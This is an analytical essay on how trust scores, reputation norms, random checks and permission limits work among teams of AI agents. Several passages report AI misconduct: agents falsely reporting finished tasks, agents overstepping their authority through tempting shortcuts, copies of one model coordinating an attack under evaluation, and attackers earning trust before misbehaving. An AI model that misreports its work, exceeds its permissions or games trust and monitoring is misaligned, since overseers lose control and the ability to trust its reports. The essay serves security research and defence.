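Making agents less reactive can make cooperation harder to sustain. According to *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, cooperation needs a higher ratio of benefit to cost to be stable if agents' opinions respond weakly to what they observe, or if their help responds weakly to their opinions. Agents that overlook errors also give their partners less reason to behave well.

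### Retaliation after a mistake

Tit-for-tat is a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, it became famous by winning the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. In the two-agent model, tit-for-tat has a = 0 and b = 1. These sum to 1, so a disturbance neither fades nor grows.

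With the usual payoffs, which the RepuNet experiments also use, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate until one of them defects by mistake. The other copies the defection in the next round, while the first returns to cooperating, and they then take turns defecting. Only another mistake can end this pattern, and it is equally likely to leave both cooperating or both defecting. From either state, the next mistake makes them take turns again. In the long run, the players therefore spend half their time taking turns defecting, a quarter both cooperating and a quarter both defecting.

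| State | Share of rounds | Points per player per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1/4 | 3 |
| They take turns defecting | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1/4 | 1 |
| Average | | 2.25 |

As long as mistakes are rare, their exact rate does not affect the average of 2.25, because fewer mistakes make each state last longer. If each player errs on 1% of moves, a state lasts about 50 rounds. The problem is therefore easy to miss in short games. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) has language models play against tit-for-tat for ten rounds, and at that error rate fewer than one game in five would contain a mistake.

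Generous tit-for-tat fixes this by forgiving a defection with some probability g. The more it forgives, the faster mistakes fade, but too much forgiveness makes cheating pay. Suppose a player defects once and then cooperates again. It gains 5 − 3 = 2 points at once. In the next round its partner retaliates with probability 1 − g, which costs the player 3 points, since it gets 0 instead of 3. Cheating does not pay as long as

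3 × (1 − g) ≥ 2, so g ≤ 1/3

(Constant defection is less tempting. It earns 1 + 4g a round, which stays below 3 until g reaches 1/2.)

At a forgiveness rate of 1/3, b falls to 2/3, and a mistake leads to two further defections on average instead of an endless series. With errors on 1% of moves, two generous players average about 2.97 points. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves that a broad class of generous strategies always settle on mutual cooperation when they play each other.

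Forgiveness costs something against players that never meant to cooperate.

| Exploiter's conduct | Tit-for-tat earns | Generous tit-for-tat earns | Exploiter earns from tit-for-tat | Exploiter earns from generous tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| Defects every other round | 2.50 | 2.17 | 2.50 | 3.00 |

The generous player gives up a third of a point per round in both cases, and it gains 0.72 with another generous player. On these figures, forgiveness is worthwhile unless exploiters make up more than about two-thirds of its partners. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) similarly finds that, when players move in turn, forgiveness is essential if there are errors but fails if exploiters dominate or cooperation is worth too little. An exploiter that defects every other round earns 3 points, the same as an honest player,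 so a designer should set the forgiveness rate a little below 1/3.

Forgiveness should also be random. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so an isolated mistake triggers no retaliation, but a player that defects every other round is never punished and averages 4 points per round. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes randomness as the solution, since an exploiter cannot tell which defections will be forgiven.

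### Retaliation among language models

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tested how a language model responded when its opponent was made to defect once. Two players each chose a quantity to produce, and their combined earnings were highest when each produced 3.75. In round 6 the experimenters raised the opponent's quantity to 5.625, and the model responded with 5.0. They then cut the opponent's quantity to 2.5, and the model went back to 3.75. The disturbance ended only after the opponent had produced less than the cooperative quantity, so the episode does not show that the model would have returned to 3.75 if the opponent had simply done the same.

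A longer memory can make conflict between agents last longer. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play four games for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the models could see. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma 92.1% of the time when it saw the last two rounds and 20.6% when it saw the last 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more regardless of the length of the history.

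Liu and colleagues suggest that a stray defection provokes retaliation, and that the record of both stays in the model's instructions for many rounds and leads to more defections. When they replaced the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length, cooperation largely recovered, so the content of the memory matters, not just its length. But they did not insert isolated errors, so the experiment can't show whether the first defections were mistakes or choices. They also used fairly small open models, and stronger ones may handle long histories better.

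An observer with a short memory, by contrast, is easy to exploit by alternating good and bad behaviour. The debugging agent could calculate its trust score from the full record but base its immediate reaction on the last few jobs.

### When private opinions drift apart

An error can grow through retaliation between just two agents. In a larger group, it can also spread because agents judge one another by how they treat third parties.

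*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) models a population in which a donor can give up some benefit to help a recipient. Others watch, sometimes misread what happened, and privately mark the donor as good or bad. The researchers tested eight social norms, known as the leading eight, that sustain full cooperation when everyone shares the same opinions.

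Under stern judging, one of these norms, an agent is good if it helps good partners and refuses bad ones, and bad if it does the reverse. Suppose the debugging agent misreads a job and marks the cleanup agent as bad, while everyone else still considers it good. If the patching agent helps the cleanup agent, the debugging agent marks the patching agent as bad for helping a bad partner. If the debugging agent refuses to help the cleanup agent, all the others mark the debugging agent as bad for refusing a good one. One misreading has led to several more bad ratings, even though every agent applied the norm correctly.

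Hilbe and colleagues calculated what follows from a single disagreement if no further errors occur. Under four of the eight norms, the group always recovers, and under two others a large group almost always does. Under stern judging, a group of N agents recovers with probability 1 − 1/N. Their equations imply that each time the disagreement changes, it is equally likely to grow or shrink by one step, so stern judging, like tit-for-tat, is on the boundary between fading and growing. In a population of 50, full recovery is 98% likely and takes about 175 interactions. In a team of four, there is a 25% chance that one agent and the rest of the team end up permanently regarding each other as bad.

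A norm that always recovers from one error can still fail when errors keep coming. In simulations with 50 agents, each agent saw 90% of interactions and misread 5% of what it saw. The group therefore made more than two misreadings per interaction, or about 400 during the 175 interactions that the norm stern judging needs to recover from one. Under consistent standing, which always recovers from a single disagreement but does so slowly, cooperation stayed below 70% once the error rate passed 5%, even if everyone saw everything. To sustain cooperation, a group has to recover from errors faster than new ones arrive.

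The researchers then let agents copy the strategies of more successful ones. Stern judging died out, and consistent standing did best, though cooperation rarely exceeded 65%. This result applies less directly to a team of software agents, because the operator chooses their rules. The drift of opinions does apply, provided the agents judge each other by whom they help. If the debugging agent judged its partners only by the quality of their work, its mistake about the cleanup agent would not affect its view of the patching agent. But it would also count a justified refusal against the agent that refused.

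### Shared information, finer scores and tolerance

The most direct remedy is to let agents share what they know. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, prove that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable if agents' opinions are statistically independent. The debugging agent then can't use its own opinion of the cleanup agent to infer the patching agent's, so it can't predict whether the patching agent will see a refusal to help as justified. Its best policy is to help everyone or no one, and neither rewards good behaviour. As opinions become more alike, cooperation becomes easier to sustain.

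Gossip can bring opinions together. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game without a fixed end in which no two agents meet twice. If only the two agents involved see what happened, self-interested agents always defect. If the recipient tells everyone, cooperation is possible as long as the value agents place on the next round, relative to the present one, is at least the cost of helping divided by the benefit. For example, if the benefit is five times the cost, agents must value the next round at least a fifth as much as the present one. Universal defection is still an equilibrium, so gossip doesn't guarantee cooperation.

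Gossip nevertheless raised cooperation in their tests with language models. It added little in the RepuNet experiments, probably because those agents could rely on their own records of partners. Such records don't help agents that never meet the same partner again.

Agents can agree with one another and still be wrong. In *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023), agents exchange opinions for a limited time, and the longer they do so, the more alike their opinions become. If one of four observers has misread a job and they copy one another at random until they agree, there is a one in four chance that they all end up wrong. If they shared the evidence about the job instead, the other three could correct the mistake.

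Another remedy is to replace good and bad with a finer scale. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) gave each agent a score from −5 to 5, which rises or falls by one with each judgement. Anyone at 0 or above counts as good. Others treat an agent at the top the same way even after five bad judgements, so a single misreading has no effect that could spread. Three of the eight norms kept cooperation at about 85% even when agents misread 10% of what they saw.

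The buffer also protects agents that have really turned bad, since it takes six bad marks to bring one down from the top. Cooperation in the simulations was highest with an intermediate number of grades. Consistent standing's share of the population at first fell, from 89% to 46%, when the scale went from two grades to three. Four of the norms did poorly on any scale because they give a bad agent credit for refusing to help another bad agent, which lets defectors repair their reputations.

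A trust score calculated with the Beta rule already has more levels than just good and bad, but it provides a buffer against failures only if it is well above the threshold for checking. With the costs used so far, one failure after 20 clean jobs is enough to make the debugging agent start checking, but after 22 clean jobs it would take two failures.

Tolerance is a third approach, but its effect depends on its form. Random forgiveness works well between two players but does not restore full cooperation here, according to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*. If the debugging agent randomly pardons an agent that the patching agent still considers bad, the pardon creates a disagreement between them.

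Observers do better when they collect more evidence before judging an agent. *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024) studies observers that can see several of an agent's actions. A University of Pennsylvania summary calls the successful rule "look twice, forgive once". The observer looks at two actions and marks the agent as bad only if both seem bad. If the observer misreads 5% of actions, the chance of condemning an agent that always behaves well falls from 5% with one look to 0.25% with two. But an agent that cheats on a random half of its jobs gets past the observer about 75% of the time, compared with 50% when the observer looks once. The rule suits software teams fairly well, because their logs make it easy to check a second action.

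### When distrust cuts off the evidence

Trust can fail to recover even if nobody retaliates or disagrees. If the debugging agent stops giving jobs to a partner it distrusts, that partner has no way to show that it is reliable. Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Observers correct only their overestimates, because they keep working with the partners they overestimate and stop working with the ones they underestimate.

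Suppose 100 observers each start with an unknown partner that fails 10% of its jobs. They use the Beta rule and stop giving it work if its score falls below 0.5, which happens as soon as its failures outnumber its successes. About 11 of the 100 will drop the partner, most of them after the first job. Their scores then stay between 0.33 and 0.5, while the other 89 learn that the partner succeeds 90% of the time. As a group, the observers underrate the partner even though none of them made a calculation error.

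A penalty factor traps more honest newcomers, because those it pushes below an isolation threshold in their first few jobs stay isolated.

Giving a distrusted partner fewer jobs instead of none does not remove the bias. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to observers that use an option less, rather than dropping it, when they think it is poor. These observers correct their underestimates more slowly than their overestimates, so at any given moment more underestimates remain.

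### What trial tasks cost

The remedy is to give distrusted agents some jobs anyway and check the results. EigenTrust does this by reserving 10% of requests for members with a score of zero.

Suppose a distrusted cleanup agent is either sound, with a 2% error rate, or bad, with a 30% error rate. The debugging agent gives it ten trial jobs, checks each one and stops at the first failure. A sound agent passes 82% of the time and a bad one 3%. The trial takes about nine checks on average for a sound agent and three for a bad one. If the debugging agent allows one failure, 98% of sound agents pass, but so do 15% of bad ones.

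Whether nine checks are worth it depends on how much the team gains by readmitting the agent. If five other sound cleanup agents are available, readmitting a sixth adds little. If the distrusted agent is the only one that knows the repository, the benefit soon outweighs the nine checks. Four observers that each ran their own trial, instead of sharing the results of one, would use four times as many checks.

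The trial jobs have to be low-risk, since the agent may really be untrustworthy, but they should be as hard as the normal work. Even so, an agent that behaves well only while the stakes are low will pass.

### What random checks cost

Trust can also cut off evidence, because an observer that stops checking a partner no longer sees whether the partner is getting worse. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, when the scripted partner D was always right, GPT-5.1's agents checked D's answer only about once in 17 games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's agents never checked it. Both models rarely checked D even without a memory of earlier games, so trust explains only part of this. If D had started to fail, the first sign would probably have been a volunteer's death, and a failure such as a deleted test would not give even that signal.

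The observer can keep gathering some evidence by checking a random share of jobs. Suppose the cleanup agent does 1,000 jobs with a 2% error rate and then degrades to 10%. An undetected failure still creates 12 units of work, and a check takes 1. With the more sensitive of the CUSUM alarms described earlier, the debugging agent needs about 25 checked jobs to notice the decline and then replaces the cleanup agent.

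Checking the sound agent takes 1 unit of work but saves 0.24 units on average by catching errors, so each check adds a net 0.76 units. Each unchecked job after the decline creates 0.96 units more work than one before it.

| Share of jobs checked | Jobs until the decline is noticed | Net cost of checks before the decline | Extra work after the decline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 38 | 456 | 494 |
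| 10% | 250 | 76 | 216 | 292 |
| 20% | 125 | 152 | 96 | 248 |
| 50% | 50 | 380 | 24 | 404 |
| 100% | 25 | 760 | 0 | 760 |

Checking about a fifth of the jobs uses the fewest units here. Checking every job uses three times as many, even without the delay penalty that made the most cautious model score worst in Chen's game. An observer that never checks saves 248 units at first, but it loses that much within 260 jobs of the decline and keeps losing more.

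The figures leave out false alarms, which become more frequent as the number of checks rises. They also depend on the observer knowing roughly how often its partners degrade. If a decline comes only once in 10,000 jobs, the best share of jobs to check drops to about 6%, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the time between declines. The amount of work created by an undetected failure matters more. If it is 120 units instead of 12, even a sound agent's 2% error rate creates an average of 2.4 units of work per unchecked job, and the debugging agent should check every job however much it trusts its partner.

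## What changing trust means for the security of collaborating agents

Checking a fifth of the jobs at random catches a partner that has become careless. An attacker is harder to catch because it can learn how the team assigns trust and plan around it. Systems such as *DynaTrust* nevertheless rely on trust scores for security and isolate any agent whose score falls too low.

### The argument in four premises

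The case for this kind of defence needs four things to be true:

1. An agent's past behaviour predicts its future behaviour.
2. The observer sees the deviations that matter.
3. The trust score falls before the agent does serious harm.
4. A lower score reduces what the agent can do.

If they all hold, a system that keeps revising its trust will take power away from a dangerous agent in time.

Trust scores are much better at finding unreliable agents than patient attackers, because past behaviour is a good guide to faults that recur. A cleanup agent that misreads file paths on 10% of its jobs will probably go on misreading them, and its score will reflect those errors. But the xz attacker's record was good until the attack. Trust scores do make an attacker work for its access, but if the team stops checking after ten clean jobs, the attacker only has to do ten honest jobs to get it.

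The observer may also miss the deviations. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave language-model agents email accounts, file storage and control of their own virtual machines, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the system's state showed otherwise. An observer that scored the agent on those reports would have raised its trust in it. It could avoid this error by inspecting the files instead of the report.

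An agent can do a job well and still overstep its authority on the way, so inspecting the result is not always enough. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, call this authorization drift. In their example, an agent drafting a follow-up email already has a sufficient contact record, but it also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox. Nobody has attacked the agent or told it to run these searches.

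Cao and colleagues built 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that the agent had no authority to take. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92.3% of its runs, but it completed only 39.9% without overstepping. An observer that checked only the finished work would have counted the other 52.4% as successes too. Because the tasks deliberately tempt agents, these figures don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The overstepping was usually avoidable, since 86% of the tasks analysed had at least one run that succeeded without it.

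The observer could instead score each action against the agent's permissions, but a system that has a list of permissions can refuse the mailbox search whatever the agent's score. Scoring conduct is most useful where the rules are unwritten, as were some of the professional norms that set boundaries in these tasks.

Timing is also a difficulty, because a trust score falls only after a deviation. In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of language-model teams, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that a defence meant to prevent harm has to act before the harm becomes irreversible. If the cleanup agent's first bad act is to publish an access key, its score will fall only after the key is public.

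Many attacks take several steps, however, and an observer that notices the cleanup agent reading a password file may stop it before it uses the password. The system can also gain time by delaying dangerous actions. If deleted files stay recoverable for a week, the team has a week to become suspicious, though a delay like this can't undo the leak of a secret.

Finally, a low trust score has to have consequences. In the negotiations that Sarker and colleagues ran, honest agents usually knew which party was obstructing the talks and still helped it block deals. A designer can avoid relying on a language model to act on the score by having ordinary software withdraw permissions when the score falls.

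Even if the cleanup agent loses its permission to delete files, it can ask the patching agent to delete them. Yang and colleagues found that blocking one step of an attack often leaves another route open. They also warn that cutting off an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, because its influence may survive in shared memory, in credentials it passed on or in other agents it started.

### The Trust Paradox study

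The four premises are about taking power away as trust falls. High trust may also be dangerous if it makes agents careless with what they know.

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tests this with pairs of language-model agents. One agent, the custodian, holds secrets, and the other, the seeker, wants help with a task. The 19 scenarios take place in companies, on deep-sea expeditions and in a Mars colony. In one, the manager of a gold company is having dinner with a client who tries to find out the warehouse password and whether the company is close to bankruptcy.

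The researchers set the custodian's trust at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 through its instructions. At the low level, for instance, they told the manager that it didn't trust Jay at all, and at the high level that it trusted him very much. They recorded 1,488 conversations, which they call interaction chains, and calculated two measures:

over-exposure rate = conversations that reveal more than the task needs ÷ all conversations

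authorization drift = average of (rate at each trust level − mean rate)²

For example, if a project manager needs the total payroll for a budget, a list of names and salaries is more than the task requires. The strictest version of the measure counts any sensitive information at all.

| Model | Over-exposure at low trust | At medium trust | At high trust | Authorization drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
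| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% | 0.027 |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% | 0.031 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% | 0.078 |

All four models revealed more at each higher level of trust. DeepSeek's mean rate is 0.347, so its authorization drift is (0.227² + 0.073² + 0.153²) ÷ 3 = 0.027.

"Drift" is a confusing name for this number, which is a variance between groups of separate conversations. The researchers cleared the agents' memories before each run, so it doesn't measure change over time. Cao and colleagues use the same name for overstepping, which is unrelated. A variance also has no direction, so a model that revealed less as trust rose could get the same score as one that revealed more.

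Xu and colleagues also report that trust improves task success, which they call a paradox because the same trust exposes agents' secrets. Their evidence for better cooperation is weak, since the success rates they give for Llama (0.05, 0.22 and 0.71) are identical to its over-exposure rates, and the graph they cite plots over-exposure. The study therefore supports only the claim that trust increases disclosure.

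Some of that disclosure may have been sensible. In one scenario, the gold warehouse is on fire and the manager cannot move the gold alone. Sharing the password with a trusted employee is arguably right, but the strict measure counts it as over-exposure.

The biggest limitation is that the custodian's trust came from an instruction. A custodian that reads "you trust Jay very much" may take it as permission to share the secret. An agent that has watched a partner complete 200 jobs without problems has evidence about the partner's work, but no hint from its operator that it may share secrets. To test whether earned trust makes agents disclose more, researchers would have to let the custodian deal with reliable and unreliable seekers for a while and then have both ask for the same secret.

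Nobody appears to have published such a test or a replication of the original. Yang and colleagues examined 44 evaluation studies, 42 of which kept team membership fixed, and concluded that current benchmarks provide little evidence about how trust changes during a run.

The program through which the agents communicated also mattered. With DeepSeek at low trust, the over-exposure rate was 12% in AgentScope and 38% in AutoGen. This 26-percentage-point difference is as large as the average effect of raising DeepSeek's trust from low to high. Results for single scenarios are erratic, probably because each rests on very few conversations. In one company scenario, GPT's rate was 0% at low trust, 100% at medium and 50% at high.

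The researchers tried two defences. One splits each secret among several custodians, so that no single agent can give it away. The other adds a guardian agent that coaches the custodian and checks its messages before they go out. The table shows the results for DeepSeek.

| Defence | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust | Average | Authorization drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 42% | 50% | 35% | 0.027 |
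| Split secrets | 21% | 30% | 39% | 30% | 0.006 |
| Guardian | 10% | 33% | 40% | 28% | 0.017 |

Splitting the secrets cut authorization drift by four-fifths, much more than the guardian did, but partly because exposure rose at low trust, which brought the three rates closer together. If the low-trust rate had stayed at 12%, drift would have fallen by about half. The guardian reduced exposure at every trust level and had the lower average. A designer who wants to keep secrets should therefore look at the over-exposure rates themselves.

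### Letting the weakest score decide

A trust score that is an average can hide a serious fault in an agent, as can the stability index from *Agent Drift*. A cleanup agent that is polite, prompt and obedient could keep a good score after it starts making false reports.

Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, propose a system that keeps five scores for each agent. They cover the accuracy of its claims, its behaviour, how well it keeps to its role, its social accountability and its compliance with institutional rules. Each score follows a version of the Beta rule with a forgetting factor and a penalty factor. The system combines them in a weighted power mean:

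combined trust = (w₁ × t₁ᵖ + … + w₅ × t₅ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here t₁ to t₅ are the five scores and w₁ to w₅ are weights that add up to 1. With p = 1, this is an ordinary average. As p becomes more negative, the result approaches the lowest score. Suppose four of the cleanup agent's scores are 0.75, its accuracy score is 0.125, and all the weights are equal.

| Value of p | Combined trust |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 0.625 |
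| −6 (used in the paper's simulation) | 0.163 |
| Approaching −∞ (lowest score) | 0.125 |

The simulation withdraws a high-risk permission when combined trust falls below 0.55. An ordinary average could let an agent with one very low score keep the permission, but the power mean would not. With equal weights and p = −6, combined trust cannot exceed 1.31 times the lowest score, however high the others are.

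Some qualities also depend on others, because an agent that gets its facts wrong cannot be relied on to keep to its role. The system therefore multiplies each dependent score by 1 − c × (1 − accuracy score), where c sets how strong the dependence is. With c = 0.5 and an accuracy score of 0.125, a role score of 0.75 falls to 0.42.

The weights shift towards whichever quality has recently caused most of the harm. An agent holds a permission only while its combined trust exceeds the threshold for that permission and the scores most relevant to the permission exceed their own thresholds. The system recalculates all this after every step, so the agent loses the permission as soon as it no longer meets these conditions.

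Nipu and colleagues claim to break the trust paradox by preventing an agent from gaining power just by behaving agreeably. They prove that an agent loses its high-risk permissions if a score on which all the others depend falls low enough, even if its behaviour score is perfect. The proof assumes that the observer has an informative check for each quality, but an observer can't use the accuracy score to detect an agent that tells the truth until the one lie that matters.

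The test was a numerical simulation of a single agent, with no language model. For 80 steps the agent passed about 90% of its checks in every category. Then its accuracy dropped to 30% while its behaviour stayed at 93%. The system withdrew the high-risk permission an average of 3.1 steps later. The researchers also drew 20,000 random sets of scores, and none broke the bounds they had proved, but this check could only have revealed a mistake in the proof or the program.

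The quick response is less impressive than it sounds because the agent's combined trust was already close to the limit while it was honest. With the paper's settings, the accuracy score is about 0.75 before the change, and two failures in a row lower it to about 0.68. That can reduce combined trust by roughly a tenth, so combined trust must have started no higher than about 0.61 to fall below 0.55 so quickly. The honest agent could therefore have lost the permission through ordinary bad luck. Nipu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

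### Judging each request

Zero-trust designs check every request, however well the agent has behaved before. The system verifies the agent's identity and whether its current task requires the requested action on that resource. If both checks pass, the system grants a short-lived permission for that action only.

Suppose the cleanup agent has a trust score of 0.95 and asks to delete a file in the authentication folder. A system that lets any agent with a score above 0.90 delete files would allow this. A zero-trust system would deny the request because the agent's task covers only temporary files. It would allow the agent to delete a temporary file, even if the agent's score were 0.30.

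A permitted action may still be a mistake, as when an agent deletes a file that looks temporary but that the tests need. A trust score can't show whether a particular deletion is a mistake, but it can help to decide which of several permitted agents gets the job and how much of its work to inspect. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes limiting the value of transactions that low-trust agents may carry out and requiring somebody to oversee them, while agents with a high reputation work with little intervention.

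The two approaches can be combined if the trust score can only narrow what the task allows. The cleanup agent might lose the right to delete more than ten files at a time when its score falls, but even a high score would not give it access to the authentication folder. Under this rule, an attacker that spends weeks building trust faces less inspection of its permitted work but gains no new permissions.

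Tight permissions also reduce how much trust the team needs. If restoring a lost test takes 12 units of work and each check takes 1 unit, the debugging agent has to check any partner whose trust score is below 0.917. If the system keeps deleted files for a week, restoring the test might take only 2 units. Skipping checks then makes sense for any partner with a score above 0.5, which could include even an almost unknown agent.

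Zero trust depends on somebody knowing what each task requires. That is easy for the cleanup agent but hard for the debugging agent, which may not know which files it needs until it has read several others. If its permissions are too narrow, it has to stop and ask for each new file. If they are too wide, it can do damage without breaking any rule, so the team again has to rely on watching what it does.

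### When the agents are copies of one model

A team can be fragile even when every member has an excellent trust score, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewers check each list of files before deletion, and each misses 10% of the faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of faults. If the reviewers are copies with a shared blind spot that hides 5% of all faults from all of them, and the rest of their misses are due to chance, all three miss about 5% of faults, which is 50 times as many.

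| Reviewers | Faults that all miss, independent reviewers | Faults that all miss, copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |

Adding a second copy removes nearly half of the missed faults, but a third makes hardly any difference. The observer can't see this from the trust scores, since every reviewer catches 90% of faults in both cases. The observer has to plant known faults, give the same ones to several reviewers and count how often they miss the same fault to discover the blind spot.

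The problem is worse if the shared weakness appears only in certain circumstances, such as when an agent opens a particular kind of file. If six copies have each done 100 clean jobs without meeting that kind of file, their combined record of 600 jobs looks strong but provides no evidence about how any of them would handle it. When such a file turns up in a folder they all use, the six agents may fail together.

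In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, Anderson sees signs of this in practice. He discusses an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on another company while they were under evaluation. Some of them reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing the same. Anderson concludes that when one copy of an agent starts to misbehave in a given situation, others are likely to follow, and that a group can be unsafe even if each member seems safe on its own.

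The incident is limited evidence about ordinary teams. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for the evaluation, and Anderson thinks the agents that joined in were probably already looking for ways to cheat. He gives no figures for how strongly the copies' failures are correlated.

Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others, which points to a weakness in reputation systems. A reputation score based on agents' reports about one another would have contained no complaints, and it might have risen if the agents had praised one another's help.

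Anderson recommends always monitoring a group with a model that differs from those in the group, ideally one from a different family. The monitor is then less likely to miss the same problems as the models it monitors, although models from different companies may still have been trained on much the same text. The planted faults would show how much independence the team has gained.

### Cutting off honest agents

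Most agents that a security system isolates may be honest. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents are malicious, and a rule isolates 90% of them but also 5% of the honest agents. The rule isolates 9 malicious agents and about 50 honest ones, so about 85% of the isolated agents are honest.

The rule may still be worth having. If a malicious agent would create 1,000 units of work and losing an honest one would create 20, isolating an agent does more good than harm when its chance of being malicious is above 2%. The agents this rule isolates have a 15% chance of being malicious on average. But if tight permissions limit the damage to 50 units, isolation is worthwhile only above 29%, and the same rule does more harm than good. Limiting what agents can do therefore protects honest agents from needless isolation as well as protecting the team from damage.

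Combining several scores can make wrongful isolation more common. Suppose an honest agent passes 90% of its checks in each of Nipu and colleagues' five categories. With a penalty factor of 3, each score settles at 0.75. If each category depends on every earlier one with a strength of 0.5, the adjusted scores fall from 0.75 for the first category to 0.44 for the last, even though the agent is equally reliable in all of them. Combined trust is then 0.52, too low for the high-risk permission.

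The system can often choose something between full access and none. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for combining security controls, separates requests that break a rule from requests that only lack proof. The system refuses a request with a forged signature, but an invoice amount that nobody has validated may be legitimate, so it asks for another source or a person's approval. The debugging agent could likewise hold back one doubtful deletion and let the cleanup agent continue with the others.

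*ATrust* (2026) applies a similar idea to what agents read. Some defences throw away a whole document when they detect a malicious instruction in it, so the agent lacks information it needs for its task. *ATrust* divides the document into segments and keeps the ones the task requires.

Mistakes about trust are harder to correct when the agents belong to different organisations. *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes teams that form for a single task and may include agents nobody has vetted. Tools for vetting models miss some dangerous ones and flag some harmless ones. The organisations often have no common authority to verify identities, and privacy rules may prevent them from sharing their logs. An agent that one company has wrongly isolated may therefore have no way to prove its good record elsewhere.

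### What current guidance asks for

In May 2026, security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (CISA, 2026). *Interagency AI Agent Guidance*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, says the guidance covers systems of several agents, each with its own tools, memory and permissions.

The agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and, until evaluation methods mature, to plan for "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted in TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises*). This advice prioritises limiting damage over predicting which agents will cause it. The code-repairing team, for example, would keep backups and make deletions recoverable even if every agent had a score of 0.99.

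Joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC recommends building in security controls from the start and introducing agents gradually, beginning with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*. Gradual introduction still lets an agent earn trust through good behaviour, so it won't stop one that is waiting for a valuable task before it misbehaves. An operator can reduce the problem by testing the agent on each new kind of task in a copy of the real system, where a failure does no harm, and by keeping limits on the damage it can do even after it passes.

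Standards for agents' permissions are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the American standards institute NIST. According to WorkOS, a company that sells login software, the draft includes the question of how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions.

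Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the NIST project would focus on organisations that can see and control the agents in their own systems. They can set permissions centrally and inspect the logs, so they can manage with modest trust scores. A company that hires a stranger's agent through an open registry has less control, so it has to rely more on the agent's reputation.
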